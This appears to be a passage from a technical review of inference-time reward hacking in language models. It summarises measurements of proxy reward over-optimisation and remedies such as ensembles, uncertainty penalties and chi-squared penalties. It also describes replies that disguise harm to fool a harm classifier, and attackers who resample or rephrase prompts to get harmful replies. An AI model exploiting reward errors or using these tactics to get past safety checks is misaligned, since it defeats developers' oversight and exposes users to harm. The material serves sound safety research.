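Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as a tilt on a learned reward gets stronger, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns once, at the point where its covariance with the learned reward is zero. Their printed theorem allows any bounded true reward, which is too general because the curve can turn several times if true quality alternates between low and high across several score levels. The claim holds for exponential tilts when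 true quality, averaged at each score level, rises and then falls (or the reverse), as in the table.

### Measured over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the "gold" reward, the score given by the 6-billion-parameter model.

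The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. For best-of-N sampling it followed the formula

gold reward = d(α − βd), where d = √KL(q||p),

with constants α and β that depend on the proxy. According to this formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers fitted it on data up to about 6 nats and then confirmed its prediction out to about 10. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher peaks, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping earlier, with no better gold reward at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings.

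Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested exponential tilts directly. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those pairs. For each of 128 test prompts, they reweighted 8,192 saved replies by the exponential of the proxy reward. This let them compute the gold reward and the KL divergence at any tilt strength without further training.

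They also derive a limit on the achievable gain. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average true reward can rise by at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the earlier bound for a normal score. The part with M arises because comparisons give information only about the replies they include. In this model, optimising beyond a divergence of about log(pM) gains nothing and risks exploiting errors. More labels help slowly: with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

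In the experiments, the best gold reward from tilting grew in line with √(log M), which explained 97–99% of its variation. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, √(log M) explained about 95%, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. These results support the growth rate well, but a developer can't use the formula to find the peak for a particular classifier.

Khalaf and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and fall when they used small proxies, which had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% of the labels wrong. In some runs the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, so the best policy was not to steer. They also built an artificial proxy that ranked replies correctly except for the 5% it rated highest, whose order it reversed. From about 50 draws onward, weighted resampling with a well-chosen λ had a true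 reward about 10% higher than best-of-N.

All of these experiments use another model's evaluations to measure general quality. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured physical safety in simulation, where the true outcome is known. A robot policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a verifier predicted the result of each and picked the best. The researchers added errors to the verifier's predictions, such as noise in the positions of objects, and counted violations such as touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand.

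Over 60 tasks with ten attempts each, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 lowered the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. A perfect verifier lowered it to 4.5%, so the verifier's errors eliminated about four-fifths of the possible reduction. Violations rose in some groups of tasks, including one involving human safety, where the share went from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. However, the researchers picked such groups to illustrate the problem, and each of these two percentages is based on 50 attempts.

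A rule that accepts only actions the verifier predicts to be safe chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates and in 161 when there were 75. A larger search finds more unsafe actions that the verifier wrongly predicts to be safe, and no rule based on the verifier's predictions can remove them.

### Remedies and their evidence

The best-supported remedy is to tilt less. A developer can have an independent judge rate a sample of base-model replies, reweight them at several values of λ, and stop where the judged harm is lowest. Khalaf and colleagues automate this search, which needs both the judge's ratings and the learned scores for the same replies. With only the learned scores, a developer cannot find that point. Khattar and colleagues drew from the 75 candidates with exponential weights instead of taking the best one. At the best strength for each error, violations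 fell from 7.8% to 5.2%, from 9.5% to 7.2% and from 9.8% to 8.2%, but no single strength was best for every error and measure.

Averaging several classifiers (an ensemble) reduces only the errors that they don't share. Suppose true harm has variance 1 and each classifier's error also has variance 1, half of it common to all of them. With one classifier, 50% of the measured improvement is real. With five, 62.5% is real, and the share stays below 67% however many are averaged. This agrees, at least in direction, with an experimental paper from 2023 by Eisenstein and co-authors, cited by Aouad and colleagues, whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

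Another approach is to trust scores less for unusual replies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical replies, uses it to estimate the uncertainty of each new reply, and subtracts that uncertainty from the reward. The paper reports that performance then kept improving with more candidates, whereas with ordinary best-of-N it rose and then fell. With a harm score, the developer would add the uncertainty instead, because higher scores are worse. In the example with disguised harm, adding 2 to the scores of disguised replies would reduce true harm at λ = −2 from 7.8% to 0.4%. This works only if the estimated uncertainty is higher for disguised replies.

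A chi-squared penalty discourages making rare outputs common more strongly than a KL penalty does. Raising a behaviour from one reply in a million to one in a thousand produces a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 1.0. The ordinary tilt in the four-score example produces 0.058 nats and 0.096 in chi-squared. Any KL limit that allows this tilt would also allow the thousandfold increase, whereas a chi-squared limit of 0.1 would allow only the tilt. Chi-squared divergence also limits the change in the average of any f to √(χ² · Var_p(f)). This bound covers the heavy-tailed errors that KL divergence cannot control, as long as their variance is finite. The mathematical case is strong, but Khalaf and colleagues mention such penalties only as related work and do not test them.

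Finally, a developer can collect new labels on the steered model's outputs and retrain the classifier. In the example at λ = −2, disguised harmful replies make up 7.7% of outputs, up from 1% before steering, so a reader of 100 outputs would probably find several. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, splitting the same optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β·d·log k to the final gold reward. They derived this from their fitted curve, assuming its constants stay the same in every round, and did not test it experimentally. On this account, new labels would not reduce the loss from selecting independent noise.

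### Small divergences and new prompts

A low KL divergence limits how far common behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2), which is 17 percentage points at 0.058 nats. This limit is useless for rare behaviour, because at the same KL divergence, something the base model does in one in a million replies can rise to one in 135. If the classifier doesn't recognise that behaviour, the average score won't show the increase either.

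Assessors should also check whether a reported KL divergence covers whole replies or is an average per token. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while its learned reward rose. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007. If that were the divergence of whole replies on those questions, accuracy could differ from the base model's by at most 6 points, by Pinsker's inequality. With only 84 questions, chance may explain part of the gap, but the logged figure may well be an average per token. A 200-token reply would then have a divergence of about 1.5 nats.

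A calibrated average also applies only to the prompts used to calibrate it, and training that helps on those prompts can make results worse on similar ones, as it did for two of the professions held out of the children's-story experiment. Even an exact tilt only multiplies the odds of harm by a fixed factor, so the resulting harm rate depends on the base rate. With λ ≈ −2.10, a base rate of 30% falls to 5%. If an attacker finds a wording with a base rate of 90%, the same tilt lowers it to 52.5%, and a base rate of 99% falls to 92%.

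There is some evidence that safety training carries over to hostile prompts. Chittepu and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of two replies was less harmful. Safe RLHF was less harmful than the starting model on 68% of prompts and more harmful on 11.5%. The CVaR version won 29% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A version that weighted the tail exponentially won 28% and lost 20%. These comparisons don't measure how often any of the models complies with an attack.

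An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly. If each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. Safety against such a user should therefore be measured by the probability of harm over all the attempts. Keeping that probability below 5% for 20 attempts would require a rate of about 0.26% per reply.
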